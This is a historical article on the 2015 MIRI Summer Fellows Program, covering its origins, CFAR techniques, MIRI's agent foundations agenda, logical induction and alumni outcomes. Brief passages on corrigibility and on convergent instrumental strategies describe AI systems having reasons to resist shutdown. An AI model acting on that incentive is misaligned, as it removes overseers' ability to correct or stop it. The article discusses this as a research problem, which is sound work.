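# The first MIRI Summer Fellows Program (July 2015)

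## Why the program was created and how its participants were chosen

The first MIRI Summer Fellows Program (MSFP) was a free three-week course for potential AI alignment researchers, held in the San Francisco Bay Area from 7 to 26 July 2015. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit that teaches techniques for reasoning and decision-making, ran it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that did mathematical research on AI alignment and wanted more collaborators, commissioned and funded the program. CFAR (2017) names MIRI as the funder, and MIRI's *2015 in review* (2016) lists the program among the events it "sponsored".

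AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what their makers or users intend. The organisers were concerned with the harder case, in which the system is more capable than the people who gave it its task. In 2015, CFAR and MIRI called this the "superintelligence alignment problem". When they advertised a later edition of the program in *AI Summer Fellows Program applications open*, they wanted systems that stay reliable "even when AI systems become much more capable than their users". MIRI estimated in *An Astounding Year* (2015) that fewer than five people in the world were working on the problem full-time in mid-2014.

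MIRI began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute. According to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, its mission then was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". By 2013 it had narrowed its work to technical research. Around the start of 2015 it published a research agenda, called agent foundations, for developing mathematical theories of how an ideal reasoner should reason, decide and trust its successors. One of the open problems was how to assign sensible probabilities to the result of a computation that nobody has finished running. This work is mathematical, which explains why MIRI sought mathematicians at least as much as programmers.

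CFAR teaches what it calls applied rationality, practical techniques meant to help people form accurate beliefs and act on their goals, mostly in residential workshops. It grew out of MIRI's circle. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, had found that people struggled to think clearly about the risks of AI, and in 2011 Anna Salamon, who had worked at MIRI since 2008, volunteered to find a way around that problem. *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality*, by Rice and Naik, lists an eight-day "minicamp" in the early summer of 2011, followed in 2012 by more camps and the name CFAR. By 2014 CFAR was running nine main workshops a year. The client and the contractor of 2015 were therefore old colleagues, which matters when weighing either one's praise of the other's work.

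### What MIRI was short of

Two events had changed MIRI's prospects. In the summer of 2014, the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book on the dangers of machines that far outperform people. In January 2015, the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a new nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, brought leading AI researchers from universities and companies to a conference in Puerto Rico. MIRI's attendees expected to spend the conference answering objections, but they found broad agreement that hard problems lay ahead. An open letter on research priorities followed the conference. According to Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker, Elon Musk also gave FLI $10 million afterwards for research on keeping AI beneficial.

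In *Grants and fundraisers*, MIRI told supporters that it had concluded in January, shortly after the conference, that funding for the field was about to improve and that it should prepare to grow. Funding did improve, and on 1 July, six days before the fellows arrived, MIRI announced $299,310 in FLI grants, including $250,000 for its research program over three years.

The research team had not grown to match. MIRI's *Final fundraiser day announcing our new team* (2015) lists three research fellows as of mid-July: Yudkowsky, Benja Fallenstein and Patrick LaVictoire. LaVictoire had joined only in March, and the number stayed level because Nate Soares gave up research on 1 June to succeed Luke Muehlhauser as executive director. Muehlhauser's departure became public on 6 May, eight days after the call for fellows went out, so MIRI changed executive directors between announcing the program and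 starting it. Soares named growing the research team as one of his top priorities.

According to CFAR's case studies of its alumni, Soares considered MIRI's research team heavily short of talent from 2013 to 2016. He thought that if any one of its researchers had not joined, the position would most likely have stayed empty. If he was right, MIRI could not have enlarged the team much just by advertising jobs or raising its salary budget, but a training course would have helped if it produced even one additional researcher.

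MIRI's appeals to donors that July are weak evidence to the contrary. In *Targets 1 and 2* (2015), which it published while the program was under way, MIRI asked for $250,000 to hire one to three of the best candidates from the fellows program and its summer workshops. But two days earlier it had said that it could already afford one more researcher, possibly two, and still keep a year's expenses in reserve. The first hire or two therefore depended on finding the right people, and money would have limited hiring only after that.

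MIRI ran two recruiting efforts that summer, the fellows program and a series of six workshops, which it said were meant to "loosen our talent bottleneck". The workshops introduced researchers to MIRI's open problems. MIRI knew that workshops could lead to hires, since Soares had attended his first in December 2013, while working at Google, and received a job offer soon afterwards. The fellows program was longer, and MIRI designed it with CFAR to teach mathematicians and AI researchers some of the skills of alignment research as well as the problems.

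### What CFAR hoped to show

CFAR's reasons had more to do with testing its own training. By the end of 2014, participants liked its workshops a great deal, and there was some evidence that they benefited. But CFAR's stated mission was to make its training matter for the world's most important problems, and participants' satisfaction did not show that it did. For 2015, its staff therefore set out to create a "minimum strategic product", apparently a play on the start-up term "minimum viable product", the simplest version of a thing that customers will use. They wanted to test whether CFAR could, at least sometimes, improve people's thinking and competence enough that they took up direct work on an important task that was short of talent.

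AI alignment fit the description very well. The field had very few workers, CFAR's leaders already thought it important, and MIRI was ready to judge whether each graduate was good enough to hire. In December 2015, CFAR's staff told donors that the fellows program had given them the opportunity they wanted, and that they had mostly dropped their other stated goals for the year to run it. The goal behind the program does predate it, since CFAR had presented that goal to donors a year earlier, although fundraising appeals tend to make motives look neater in hindsight.

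### The call for applicants

Salamon, by then CFAR's executive director, announced the program on the online forum LessWrong on 28 April 2015. She wrote that CFAR would run it "for MIRI" in July, that it aimed to make participants better at technical alignment research, and that it would try to build four skills, which she named.

Anyone interested, or "possibly-interested", could sign up for an admissions interview by filling in a two-minute form. CFAR would look for both mathematical aptitude and knowledge but set no formal prerequisites. Salamon expected participants to differ in whether they already knew CFAR's techniques and whether they had read the Sequences, Yudkowsky's long series of essays on reasoning. She planned to have participants teach one another and to split them into sections where their levels differed too much.

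The course was free for those CFAR invited. People in exceptional financial need could ask to have some or all of their travel costs covered, and applicants from any country were welcome. Salamon also asked readers to share the post with anyone they thought should attend, saying that humanity's skill at handling the alignment problem might depend on the talent applied to it.

The program was at first conditional on CFAR finding at least 14 good participants. Salamon gave this condition after a reader pointed out that summers are valuable and that it is hard to arrange a fallback, such as an internship, without knowing what an event depends on. She said applications looked promising, but she could not yet be certain. She later said that the program was definitely on, that the group "looks awesome", and that people could still apply. CFAR was evidently admitting people as they applied rather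 than comparing all applicants after a single deadline.

CFAR did not publish how many people applied or what share it turned down, so how selective the process was is unknown. There is also no public account of what the interviewers asked.

### Ten weeks' notice

The announcement came exactly ten weeks before the program's first day, and comments under Salamon's post raised concerns about the short notice. One reader objected that most people would already have made their summer plans, and that taking three weeks away from work or study requires a lot of advance warning. Salamon had reported that applications seemed good, and another reader asked whether she meant their number or their quality. Stronger candidates were more likely to have other plans, the reader reasoned, so a late call might fill every place and still miss the best people.

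Salamon largely agreed. She replied that the program was "a last-minute idea" and that CFAR had considered waiting until the next year for this reason, but starting had seemed better. She felt bad for people who were hearing of it late and had to choose between breaking their plans and hoping for another edition, which she did not promise. She answered "Both, actually" to the question of number versus quality.

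Salamon's main defence was that nobody could have planned the program a year earlier, because the Overton window on AI risk (the range of views people can voice in public without seeming eccentric) had moved since then. A reader doubted that this mattered, since most people who would want to come had presumably cared about AI risk before it became respectable. Salamon replied that strong mathematicians who would have been harder to interest before were now applying, and that CFAR, which wanted to appeal to a wide audience, could now run a program for MIRI with less harm to its image.

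One commenter continued to object, saying that CFAR or MIRI had rushed things before and that the same event on the same dates would be strictly better if the organisers had thought of it sooner. He accepted two possible excuses for the rush, that an organisation may be short of ideas but not resources, or that an idea may make sense only because of something it has just learned. He would "stop moaning" if CFAR was already pushing against both limits. Salamon attributed the rush partly to too little advance planning and partly to an unusual willingness to try things, and pointed out that the 2011 minicamp had come about the same way and had led to CFAR.

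Her Overton argument is an instance of the second excuse, and it is convincing for 2014 but less so for the spring of 2015. MIRI decided in January, right after the conference, to grow, but the call for applicants did not appear until the end of April. A call three months earlier would have reached students before they made their summer plans. No published account gives the date when the organisers thought of the program, so it is impossible to tell whether they lost those months or had not yet had the idea.

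It is even harder to judge whether the short notice kept good people away, because there is no record of those who didn't come. CFAR names three participants. Scott Garrabrant was a doctoral student in mathematics at UCLA, a year from finishing. He had already made progress on some of MIRI's problems and had proposed a conjecture at the first of its 2015 workshops. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a graduate student in logic at Berkeley, was interested in AI safety before he came, as was Eric Bruylant, who had read widely about it online. All three fit the sceptical reader's guess that the program would attract people already interested in the subject. But CFAR picked them for a document about its own influence, so they are weak evidence about the rest of the group, or about Salamon's newly interested mathematicians.

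### Place, numbers and staff

Accounts of the program give its location only as the Bay Area. Berkeley is a natural guess because MIRI had its offices there, but no source confirms it.

The number of participants is also missing. CFAR presumably reached its minimum of 14, since it went ahead with the program, but the evidence doesn't support a more precise figure. MIRI's *2016 summer program recap* (2016) reports 14 attendees, ranging from undergraduates and startup founders to assistant professors, but it is describing the following year's 16-day program.

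Nobody published a list of instructors. CFAR's staff wrote afterwards that the program had required much new curriculum and that their teachers had needed to learn a good deal themselves, so CFAR's staff clearly did some of the teaching. When two new colleagues arrived in October 2015, CFAR already had six full-time staff: Salamon, Val Smith, Kenzi Amodei, Julia Galef, Dan Keys and Davis Kingsley. There is no record of which of the six taught in July, or of what part, if any, MIRI's three researchers played. The researchers had time to take part, since they had finished the fourth summer workshop by 16 July and the fifth was not due until early August.

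The $111,757 grant that FLI recommended for CFAR on 1 July 2015 did not pay for the fellows program, though Rice and Naik leave that possibility open. It was for a different CFAR project, a workshop planned for 2016. According to Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Anna Salamon*, the workshop would train 45 promising AI students, from undergraduates to postdocs, in the thinking skills most relevant to alignment. FLI paid out the money on 1 September 2015, five weeks after the fellows had gone home. That December, CFAR listed the student workshop and a second MIRI Summer Fellows Program as separate items in its plans for the coming year.

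## What the three weeks taught

Salamon's call for applicants promised to raise participants "as far as possible in four skills". This section has to rely on the 2018 version of her list instead of the original. *AI Summer Fellows Program*, CFAR and MIRI's call for that year's edition, introduces the list with almost the same sentence. CFAR and MIRI probably adapted the list from Salamon's post, but two other editions came in between, and the details may have changed.

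### The four skills

The first skill was CFAR's applied rationality, including material from its introductory workshops and more advanced material it kept for alumni. In one CFAR exercise, people estimate how many minutes they will spend commuting over the next year, then how many they might save by setting a five-minute timer and looking for improvements. Someone who travels 40 minutes each way on 230 days spends 18,400 minutes commuting, so a route 5 percent faster would save about 15 hours.

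The second was careful reasoning about the foundations of AI and other philosophically tricky problems, the subject of Yudkowsky's Sequences. The 2018 call gave the examples of reductionism (explaining a thing through its parts) and anthropics (reasoning from one's existence as an observer). CFAR and MIRI wanted people to handle anthropics "without getting lost in words".

A standard puzzle, which the fellows may or may not have discussed, shows how that happens. An experimenter puts a woman to sleep and tosses a coin. On heads she wakes once. On tails she wakes twice, and the second time she doesn't remember the first. When she wakes, how likely should she think heads is? Some people answer a half and others a third, and they can argue for hours about what "likely" means. It helps to ask what she would pay for a ticket that is worth a dollar if the coin landed heads. If she buys one at every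 waking, she breaks even at a third of a dollar, because on tails she pays twice. If she buys only one ticket in the whole experiment, she breaks even at half a dollar.

The third subject was forecasting, both of AI and of what various efforts to make it safe would achieve, with Bostrom's *Superintelligence* as the model. A participant might split a prediction about AI into the events it depended on and assign a probability to each.

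The fourth was doing technical alignment research while watching one's own habits of thought. Jessica Taylor, who joined MIRI in August 2015 after a different CFAR workshop, told CFAR that when she got stuck on a research question, she would ask herself "Why do I even think this is possible?" and explore the intuitions that came up. She said this often helped her make progress again. CFAR calls this kind of introspection focusing.

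A year later the list was reworded but kept the same order. In CFAR's *MIRI Summer Fellows Program 2019* (2019), the first skill is "doing rationality inside a human brain" and the second is mainly about noticing where an explanation fails to connect. The third has become a grounding in the field's open questions and the disagreements among its leading figures. This third item is the least likely to resemble its 2015 counterpart, because the field was so small then.

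There is separate evidence that the 2015 program included at least the second skill. CFAR prepared for the program with two small workshops. In the first, which lasted a day, participants applied the style of reasoning in the Sequences to daily life and to large-scale risks. In the other, they spent two days applying it to the analysis of AI risk. CFAR's staff also wrote afterwards that training people to work on AI risk had changed how they taught that material.

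### Techniques from CFAR

Benson-Tilsen, the Berkeley logic student, credited four CFAR techniques with making him a better researcher: double crux, trigger-action plans, urge propagation and goal factoring. He may not have learned all of them in July 2015, but no other 2015 fellow has left such a specific list.

Double crux is a procedure for two people who disagree. Each looks for a crux, a claim that would change their mind about the main question if it turned out to be wrong. They compare cruxes until they find one they share, then investigate that instead of the original question. CFAR had people practise without the internet on trivia questions, such as how many barrels of oil the world bought in 1970. If one player guessed far higher than the other, they might discover that the higher guesser thought poor countries burned a lot of oil, while the other thought they burned hardly any.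 They could then work on that smaller question, and evidence about it should change at least one player's guess.

Double crux had a clear appeal at MIRI, where alignment researchers worked on systems that did not exist and so could rarely settle an argument by running an experiment. Soares told CFAR that the technique had helped MIRI's researchers collaborate. In a solitary version, internal double crux, a person treats two of their own conflicting beliefs as the two parties. Garrabrant used it at MIRI to find a new way of thinking about a research question.

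A trigger-action plan is a decision made in advance, in the form "when this happens, I will do that". The trigger should be something concrete that the person is sure to notice, and the action should be small enough to do on the spot. The person then mentally rehearses the plan until the trigger brings the action to mind. For example, "When I write the word 'clearly', I will stop and prove the step" is a better plan than "I will check my proofs more carefully", which has no concrete trigger.

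In goal factoring, a person takes something they do, or feel reluctant to do, and lists every purpose it serves and every drawback they dread. They then look for another way to get each benefit or remove each drawback. Fallenstein had done this two years before the fellows program. She had been unwilling to leave her doctoral program for MIRI and could not say why. After a CFAR workshop in July 2013, she talked with a staff member and worked out the reasons, found that the drawbacks were fixable, and planned a move that met her needs.

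The remaining technique, urge propagation, is meant to connect a distant goal to the dull next step, so that you feel like taking that step.

### How to become a better scientist

These techniques mostly came from CFAR's existing stock. MIRI's fee also covered the time CFAR spent developing the new curriculum. In December 2015, CFAR's staff described the curriculum's theme as "how to become a better scientist" and linked to a working document they called a "highly incoherent" version of some of the skills they had tried to teach. Judging by that description, the staff seem to have been working the subject out as they taught it.

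According to the staff, it helped that the fellows were themselves trying to model processes resembling minds, and that they "stubbornly insisted" on building models of whatever their instructors were trying to convey. The fellows evidently wanted to know what a technique did and why it should work, while an ordinary workshop participant can use one because it seems to help.

CFAR's staff partly credited the program with a change in their theory. They had thought of forming accurate beliefs, getting things done and caring about the world as separate goals for their training, and they now saw one skill behind all three. Their example was a person who is often late and doesn't want to be. That person either wrongly predicts what will make them late or has an unresolved disagreement with themselves about whether lateness does any harm. They could then use internal double crux to treat lateness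 as a question of fact.

By the end of 2015, CFAR had also changed its regular workshops, packing the techniques into the first two days and spending the second half on combining them, with participants tutoring one another. Salamon had planned for the fellows to teach one another too, but the staff did not say whether the new format came from the fellows program.

### MIRI's open problems

The other half of the subject matter was MIRI's agent foundations agenda. In MIRI's review of the year, Malo Bourgon (2016) listed the agenda's three parts as high reliability, error tolerance and value specification. High reliability covered logical uncertainty, decision theory, Vingean reflection and naturalized induction, which is the problem of learning about a world that contains the learner. MIRI's *Aligning advanced AI with human interests* explains that the institute studied settings where standard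 theories of probability and decision often break down, for instance because computation takes substantial resources or because there is no sharp line between the agent and its environment.

Decision theory studies which action a reasoner should choose, given what it believes and wants. The usual method is to compare what would happen under each action. But a program's code determines its choice, so it is unclear what "what would happen" means for an action the program will never choose.

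One of MIRI's surprising results here concerns two programs that play a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. Each program can read the other's code and cooperates only if it can prove that the other will. Both cooperate, even though it might seem that each would wait forever for the other. This is because a proof that both cooperate would cause both to cooperate, and by Löb's theorem, a result in logic, a system that can prove "if this statement is provable, it is true" can also prove the statement. The programs can therefore find the proof, and neither will cooperate with a program that betrays it. Andrew Critch, who joined MIRI in September 2015, proved a version of this result that holds for programs with limited computing resources.

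Vingean reflection is named after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who had trouble writing characters smarter than himself. An AI system that builds a smarter successor cannot predict the successor's individual decisions, so it needs some other reason to trust the successor. This is hard to establish mathematically because a consistent proof system cannot, in general, prove that everything it proves is true, and so cannot prove that a successor with the same reasoning is reliable. That August, Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar published a partial solution in which each system in an infinite chain trusts the next, provided that no system can keep passing a task down the chain forever.

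Corrigibility, a topic within error tolerance, means accepting correction. A system pursuing almost any goal will achieve less of it if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to resist. The problem is how to design a system that lets its makers switch it off or change it, even when they have given it the wrong goal.

Value specification is the problem of choosing the system's goal. Nobody can write out everything people care about, so the system would have to learn much of it. Researchers would need to work out what it should learn from and how it should act in situations its training didn't cover.

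No source lists which of these topics the 2015 fellows studied. Bourgon ranked corrigibility as a mid-level priority for MIRI in 2015 and value learning as a low one. The 2018 call listed crash courses in reflection, logical uncertainty and decision theory, all from the high-reliability part of the agenda. So the first program probably also favored high-reliability topics, but this is a guess.

### The 2016 timetable

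There is no public day-by-day schedule for 2015. The closest available record is the outline MIRI published after running the second program with CFAR in the summer of 2016. That program began with a four-day CFAR retreat and a rest day, followed by two days on MIRI's research agenda and three days in which attendees worked together on research topics, much as they would at a MIRI workshop. After another day off, they spent the last three days practicing forecasting in the style of the psychologist Philip Tetlock, meeting one-on-one with MIRI researchers, discussing "security mindset" (the habit of looking for ways a system could fail), and planning future research. The outline covers 14 of the program's 16 days, so perhaps MIRI left out the days of arrival and departure.

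Two days was very little time to cover an agenda this size. In its research guide, MIRI told newcomers to make sure they knew the basics, such as probability theory, and then study one topic in depth. The 2016 attendees got a brief overview in those two days and could go into depth only during the three days of joint research.

The main parts of this apply to 2015 too. A 2017 notice, also titled *AI Summer Fellows Program*, described that year's course as combining CFAR's material, content on alignment research and time to do research together, like the previous two. Its author was one of the researchers due to take part.

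The 2016 program may have divided its time differently. The first program lasted 20 days, and MIRI's *Announcing a new colloquium series and fellows program* (2016) called the second "smaller and more focused" without specifying what had been cut. CFAR's staff also felt they had missed a lot of opportunities in 2015 and meant to take them the second time, so the 2016 timetable may include their corrections to the first one. It cannot show that the 2015 fellows began with a CFAR retreat or practised forecasting for a day. MIRI offered everyone free room and board in 2016, but that doesn't show that the 2015 fellows lived together.

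### What participants described

The fellows' accounts are short, and most come from case studies that CFAR published to show its influence. Bruylant described the mindset of the people at CFAR as "the exact opposite of learned helplessness", the psychologists' term for giving up because past efforts made no difference. He said it helped him to be around that attitude and to get better at noticing what was going on in his own mind. Benson-Tilsen said he had similarly started to examine how he did research, and that thinking more about the big picture had been essential to his work since.

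Another participant was less enthusiastic in an online discussion in December 2015. He doubted that anyone had gained new skills. He thought people had instead learned about new ideas, used skills they already had, made social connections, and ended up "becoming convinced of various positions". His description makes the program sound more like a long research retreat than a course. The two kinds of account are compatible, since people can pick up an attitude from those around them as easily as from a class. None of these fellows described a particular lesson or an ordinary day.

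## What participants went on to do

Scott Garrabrant, the UCLA mathematician, is the best-documented of the 2015 fellows. When he arrived, he was choosing between a postdoc in combinatorics and a job at MIRI after his doctorate. He told CFAR that the program made him commit to MIRI and hurry to finish his degree. He finished in five months, which he thought probably brought him to MIRI about half a year sooner. He credited the people around him, who got him excited about MIRI and encouraged him to "graduate at a weird time".

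Garrabrant became a full-time research fellow at MIRI in December 2015. He had already been doing research for MIRI. Malo Bourgon's review of the year lists him among the research associates, researchers at other institutions whom MIRI began to pay after its summer fundraiser.

### Two demands on a reasoner

Garrabrant worked mainly on logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about statements whose truth logic already fixes but which nobody has yet computed or proved. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) explains it with a computer whose output you don't know. If the output depends on a coin toss you didn't see, you have to go and look. The uncertainty is logical if you know exactly what the program does, such as finding whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even, but haven't had time to work out the answer. You could then settle the matter just by thinking.

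Standard probability theory doesn't allow for the second case. It requires that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Suppose the 87,653rd digit is a 7. Every statement implies every mathematical truth, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies that the digit is a 7. A perfect probabilistic reasoner must therefore be as sure of the digit as it is that 1 + 1 = 2, and it would need to know all such answers before it started.

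A reasoner with limited time needs other rules, and Bourgon describes two. The first is that probabilities should be consistent with the logical relationships the reasoner knows about. For example, "this computation outputs a 3" and "this computation outputs a 7" cannot both be true, so their probabilities should add up to at most 1, even if the reasoner cannot run the computation. The second is that the reasoner should learn from patterns, so after seeing enough digits of π, it should expect 8 and 3 to appear equally often, even without a proof that they do.

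It is easy to satisfy either rule and break the other. Someone could give a 91 percent chance that a distant digit of π is a 7 and 1 percent to each of the other nine digits. Those chances are consistent because they add up to 100 percent, but they don't fit the digits of π we have seen. Or suppose that 60 percent of short programs output a 3 and 60 percent of slow programs output a 7. Someone relying only on these rates might give a short, slow program a 60 percent chance of each output, which adds up to more than 100 percent.

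In 2015, MIRI's researchers developed one algorithm for consistency and another for patterns. Bourgon wrote that the two approaches "seemed to preclude each other", but did not explain why. Averaging their answers would not work. If the consistent algorithm gave 50 percent to each of the program's two outputs and the pattern-learner gave 60, the averages would be 55 percent each, which still add up to more than 100. For the digit of π, averaging 91 percent with a sensible 10 gives about 50, which no pattern supports. MIRI needed a single algorithm that was consistent and also learned patterns.

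Bourgon thought splitting the problem this way was probably MIRI's most important research advance of the year. He dated it to late 2015 and the very beginning of 2016, months after the fellows had gone home, so they probably did not begin it in July.

### A market in mathematical claims

Garrabrant thought of the solution on his walk to work, Bourgon said in MIRI's public online Q&A that October (MIRI, 2016). Garrabrant published it as "logical induction" with Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, another 2015 fellow, and with Critch, Soares and Taylor of MIRI.

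The method treats probabilities as prices. Every mathematical statement has a share that pays a dollar if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. A reasoner who thinks a statement is 60 percent likely must buy or sell its shares at 60 cents. The reasoner sets new prices every day, while a slow theorem prover adds to a list of proved statements.

The traders are computer programs that respond to each day's prices with orders to buy and sell. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses stay within a fixed limit while its possible gains grow without limit. Garrabrant and colleagues calculate these gains and losses by valuing the trader's shares under every combination of true and false statements that the theorem prover has not yet ruled out. A market is a logical inductor if no efficient trader can exploit it. A trader is efficient, roughly, if the time it needs to work out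 its orders for day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

For example, suppose the market always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and a trader buys one share a day. If the theorem prover takes ten days to prove the statement, the trader has risked at most $5. After that, it pays 50 cents a day for something worth a dollar, and its profit grows without limit. A logical inductor therefore cannot keep that price.

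The same rule enforces consistency. If shares in "outputs a 3" and "outputs a 7" each cost 60 cents, a trader can sell one of each for $1.20. At most one of the claims is true, so the trader will owe at most a dollar and keep at least 20 cents. This strategy relies only on the fact that the two outputs exclude each other. If the prices of such pairs kept adding up to well over a dollar, the trader could repeat it forever.

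It also forces the market to learn from patterns. Suppose that, for one distant digit of π after another, the market charges 15 cents for a share that pays a dollar if the digit is an 8. A trader that always sells will have to pay out about one time in ten, so it makes 5 cents per share on average. If the price were 5 cents, the trader would buy instead. The price therefore has to approach 10 cents, and so does the price for a 3. This assumes that each digit appears a tenth of the time and that no efficient method can predict where. If such a method existed, some trader would use it, and the prices would have to reflect its predictions.

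The paper's main theorem is that, for any theorem prover, there is a logical inductor that a computer can run, meaning a market that can withstand every efficient trader at once. The algorithm combines the traders into one big trader, adding more of them each day and limiting how much each can lose. It then searches for prices at which the big trader can make almost no money.

This seems circular, because the trades and the prices depend on each other. Take the sentence "the price of this sentence today is below 50 cents". A trader that buys whenever the price is below 50 cents and sells otherwise will trade at every price. The definition therefore requires a trader's orders to change continuously with the price, so that a trader that goes from buying to selling does neither at some price in between.

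### What the method guarantees

A logical inductor can learn to predict results long before the theorem prover reaches them. For example, a program might always output 0, 1 or 2, although there is no general proof that it does, and take longer and longer to run on larger inputs. Running it on any one input proves the claim for that input. For all large enough n, a logical inductor will be almost certain of the claim about input n by day n, even if the run won't finish for another million days. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to how the mathematician G. H. Hardy could come to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after checking enough of them.

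The full paper lists 17 properties that people have wanted from a reasoner of this kind. The researchers designed logical induction to have just two of them: a computer can run it, and no efficient trader can exploit it. They proved that ten more follow from the rule about trading. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), the shorter conference version, lists only the twelve properties that logical inductors have and omits the other five, including being efficient enough to use.

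The full paper calls the method "ultimately impractical". The algorithm is extremely slow, and its guarantees concern what happens eventually. You could set every price to zero on the 23rd day and still have a logical inductor, because the definition ignores any finite number of bad days.

There is also no general way to calculate how long to wait for good prices. Suppose you could compute, for any provable statement, a deadline after which its price would stay above 99 cents, another for 99.9 cents, and so on. You could then test any statement by searching for a proof while watching for a missed deadline, because the price of an unprovable statement never approaches a full dollar and would eventually miss one. This program would decide whether any statement is provable, and logicians have shown that no program can do this for theories rich enough to describe computations.

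Logical inductors also have no way to select which questions to work on, so you can't direct one at a particular conjecture. They are not guaranteed to give sensible answers about what would follow if a false statement were true, and MIRI's work on decision theory needed such answers. The researchers hoped that someone could build practical approximations for limited areas of reasoning, but they had not tested this.

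Soares was delighted. A year earlier, he had named five big open problems and said he would be thrilled by serious progress on any of them within five years. In the October 2016 question session, he credited Garrabrant with "serious progress on two (maybe three)". His colleague Rob Bensinger reported a more mixed reception outside MIRI. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson thought the paper important and theoretically interesting, while Open Philanthropy's reviewers had been unimpressed by preliminary results.

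The paper thanks attendees of "the MIRI summer fellows program" for contributions, without naming them or giving a year. MIRI had run the program twice by then, so the thanks may be for the 2015 fellows, the 2016 fellows or both.

### How many researchers MIRI gained

MIRI published two counts of its recruits that seem inconsistent. In his review, Malo Bourgon credits the fellows program and the six summer workshops together with job offers to two people, Garrabrant and Mihály Bárász. In its recap of its 2016 events, MIRI credits the 2015 program alone with "one full-time and two part-time MIRI researchers", without naming them.

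The review counts offers from seven events, while the recap counts people from one event who worked for MIRI. Garrabrant is almost certainly the full-time researcher. Bárász had accepted an offer by October 2016 but had not started. He had evidently still not started the following spring, when MIRI called the arrival of two other recruits the beginning of its first wave of new research fellowships since 2015. He may not have attended the fellows program, since the review doesn't specify which of the seven events he came to. He had already attended MIRI's first research workshop.

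Benson-Tilsen attended the program and then worked as a paid research associate while studying at Berkeley, so he was probably one of the two part-time researchers. No source confirms this, and there is no likely candidate for the other.

### Benson-Tilsen and Bruylant

Before the program, Benson-Tilsen had assumed he would need several more years of education before he could contribute to alignment research. He told CFAR that attending the program made him realise he didn't need anyone's permission to start.

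He soon wrote a paper, with contributions from Soares, on strategies that, in MIRI's summary, tend to be useful for most possible ends. One such strategy is to avoid being switched off. Bourgon also credits him with helping to clarify which kinds of self-reference are possible for a reasoner that assigns probabilities to statements about itself. He helped with Garrabrant's research and with preparing MIRI's papers, and in June 2017 he took leave from his doctoral program to join MIRI full-time, according to MIRI's *Our Team*. At least two alumni of the 2015 program therefore became full-time MIRI researchers, one more than in the 2016 count.

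While Eric Bruylant was in the Bay Area for the program, he heard about Arbital from its co-founder Alexei Andreev. Arbital was a small startup building an online platform for discussing complicated subjects, based on an idea of Yudkowsky's. In early 2016, Bruylant decided he might be well suited to building its user community and got back in touch with Andreev. By January 2017 he was Arbital's "community architect", a job that also involved predicting how new features would affect users. He said the program had given him skills and a social network that let him act on some of his ambitious ideas, and that he had learned to talk about them in a way that built momentum.

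CFAR described the later work of only these three participants. If the program reached its planned minimum of 14, there were at least 11 others, and neither CFAR nor MIRI has published an account of what they did afterward. There is no record of any fellow starting a particular project during the three weeks.

### MIRI changes direction

Garrabrant was still on MIRI's Agent Foundations team in 2024, when the institute stopped supporting it. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) explained that the institute's top priority was now public communication and policy. MIRI had become more pessimistic about humanity solving the alignment problem in time, and relatively more hopeful that governments could agree to halt the development of the most advanced AI.

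In June, MIRI (2024) announced that Garrabrant and the rest of the team would leave at the end of the month and continue as independent researchers. Soares and Yudkowsky had originally sponsored the team, but because AI was advancing quickly, they had come to doubt that this kind of research would yield significant results soon enough. MIRI's leaders praised the team's work but let it go after considering whether to give it a new focus or keep it as an independent group under MIRI's fiscal sponsorship, with its own restricted funding.

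In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (abramdemski, 2024), Garrabrant's colleague Abram Demski wrote that MIRI had "eliminated" the team, and that he had been out of a job for over a month and had not yet secured funding to continue. It is unclear how Garrabrant supported himself after leaving, or what he has worked on since. The announcement did not mention Benson-Tilsen. He may have already left, but MIRI's staff page is not a reliable guide, because it still listed Garrabrant and Demski in December 2024.

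MIRI has since gone back to using a fellowship to find staff, this time in technical governance. Its Technical Governance Team works on policy and has commented on drafts of the US government's guidance on managing AI risk. In December 2025, members of the team invited applications for an eight-week program between February and August 2026 (yams, peterbarnett and colleagues, 2025, *Announcing*). Fellows would choose a project in the first week and spend the other seven on it. One of the main goals was to find people to hire full-time.

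## Whether the program succeeded

In a December 2015 fundraising appeal, CFAR quoted Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, calling the fellows program "a resounding success". He said that many participants had gained skills relevant to alignment research, that the program had led directly to several MIRI hires, and that CFAR had figured out how to develop such talent in practice.

The fellow who doubted that anyone had gained new skills replied in the comments that this was "a little strong". He thought the new ideas, the persuasion and the social connections were "more than enough to explain the new hires". He called the program an interesting experiment but found its results hard to evaluate.

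Soares answered that the program appeared to have had "drastic good effects on a few people" and that at least one of the hires would not have happened without it. He did not claim that it had developed skill in every participant, or even in the median one. Another reader asked whether he was judging the program by its best participants, and he said yes. He had assumed that a program like this would normally nudge a few people slightly toward alignment research. He therefore considered it a resounding success to turn even one very talented person into a researcher in three weeks, and turning half the participants into researchers would have astonished him.

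This is a much narrower claim than the one CFAR printed. "Many" can mean fewer than half, so Soares did not contradict himself, but he was now defending only the claims that the program had greatly affected a few people and led to one hire. In his replies, he did not defend CFAR's statement that it knew how to develop talent, which its donors had the most reason to care about.

The narrower claim would have been enough for MIRI. It had three researchers that July, so one more was a large addition, and it mattered little whether a class or a friendship had persuaded the person to come. CFAR wanted to test its training, so it had much more reason to care about the cause. If the participant was right about the hires, three weeks with alignment researchers might have led to them without any classes.

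### What a researcher cost

Another commenter, writing "as a mathematician", defended the program solely on the basis of its hires. They said it had produced two excellent researchers for MIRI, "excluding myself", so the commenter was probably also a recent MIRI recruit and not a neutral judge. They said that turning a small number of top researchers to full-time AI safety work for less than $100,000 was extremely effective, and that they had heard from rich AI companies that wanted to set up safety divisions but could not find suitable people.

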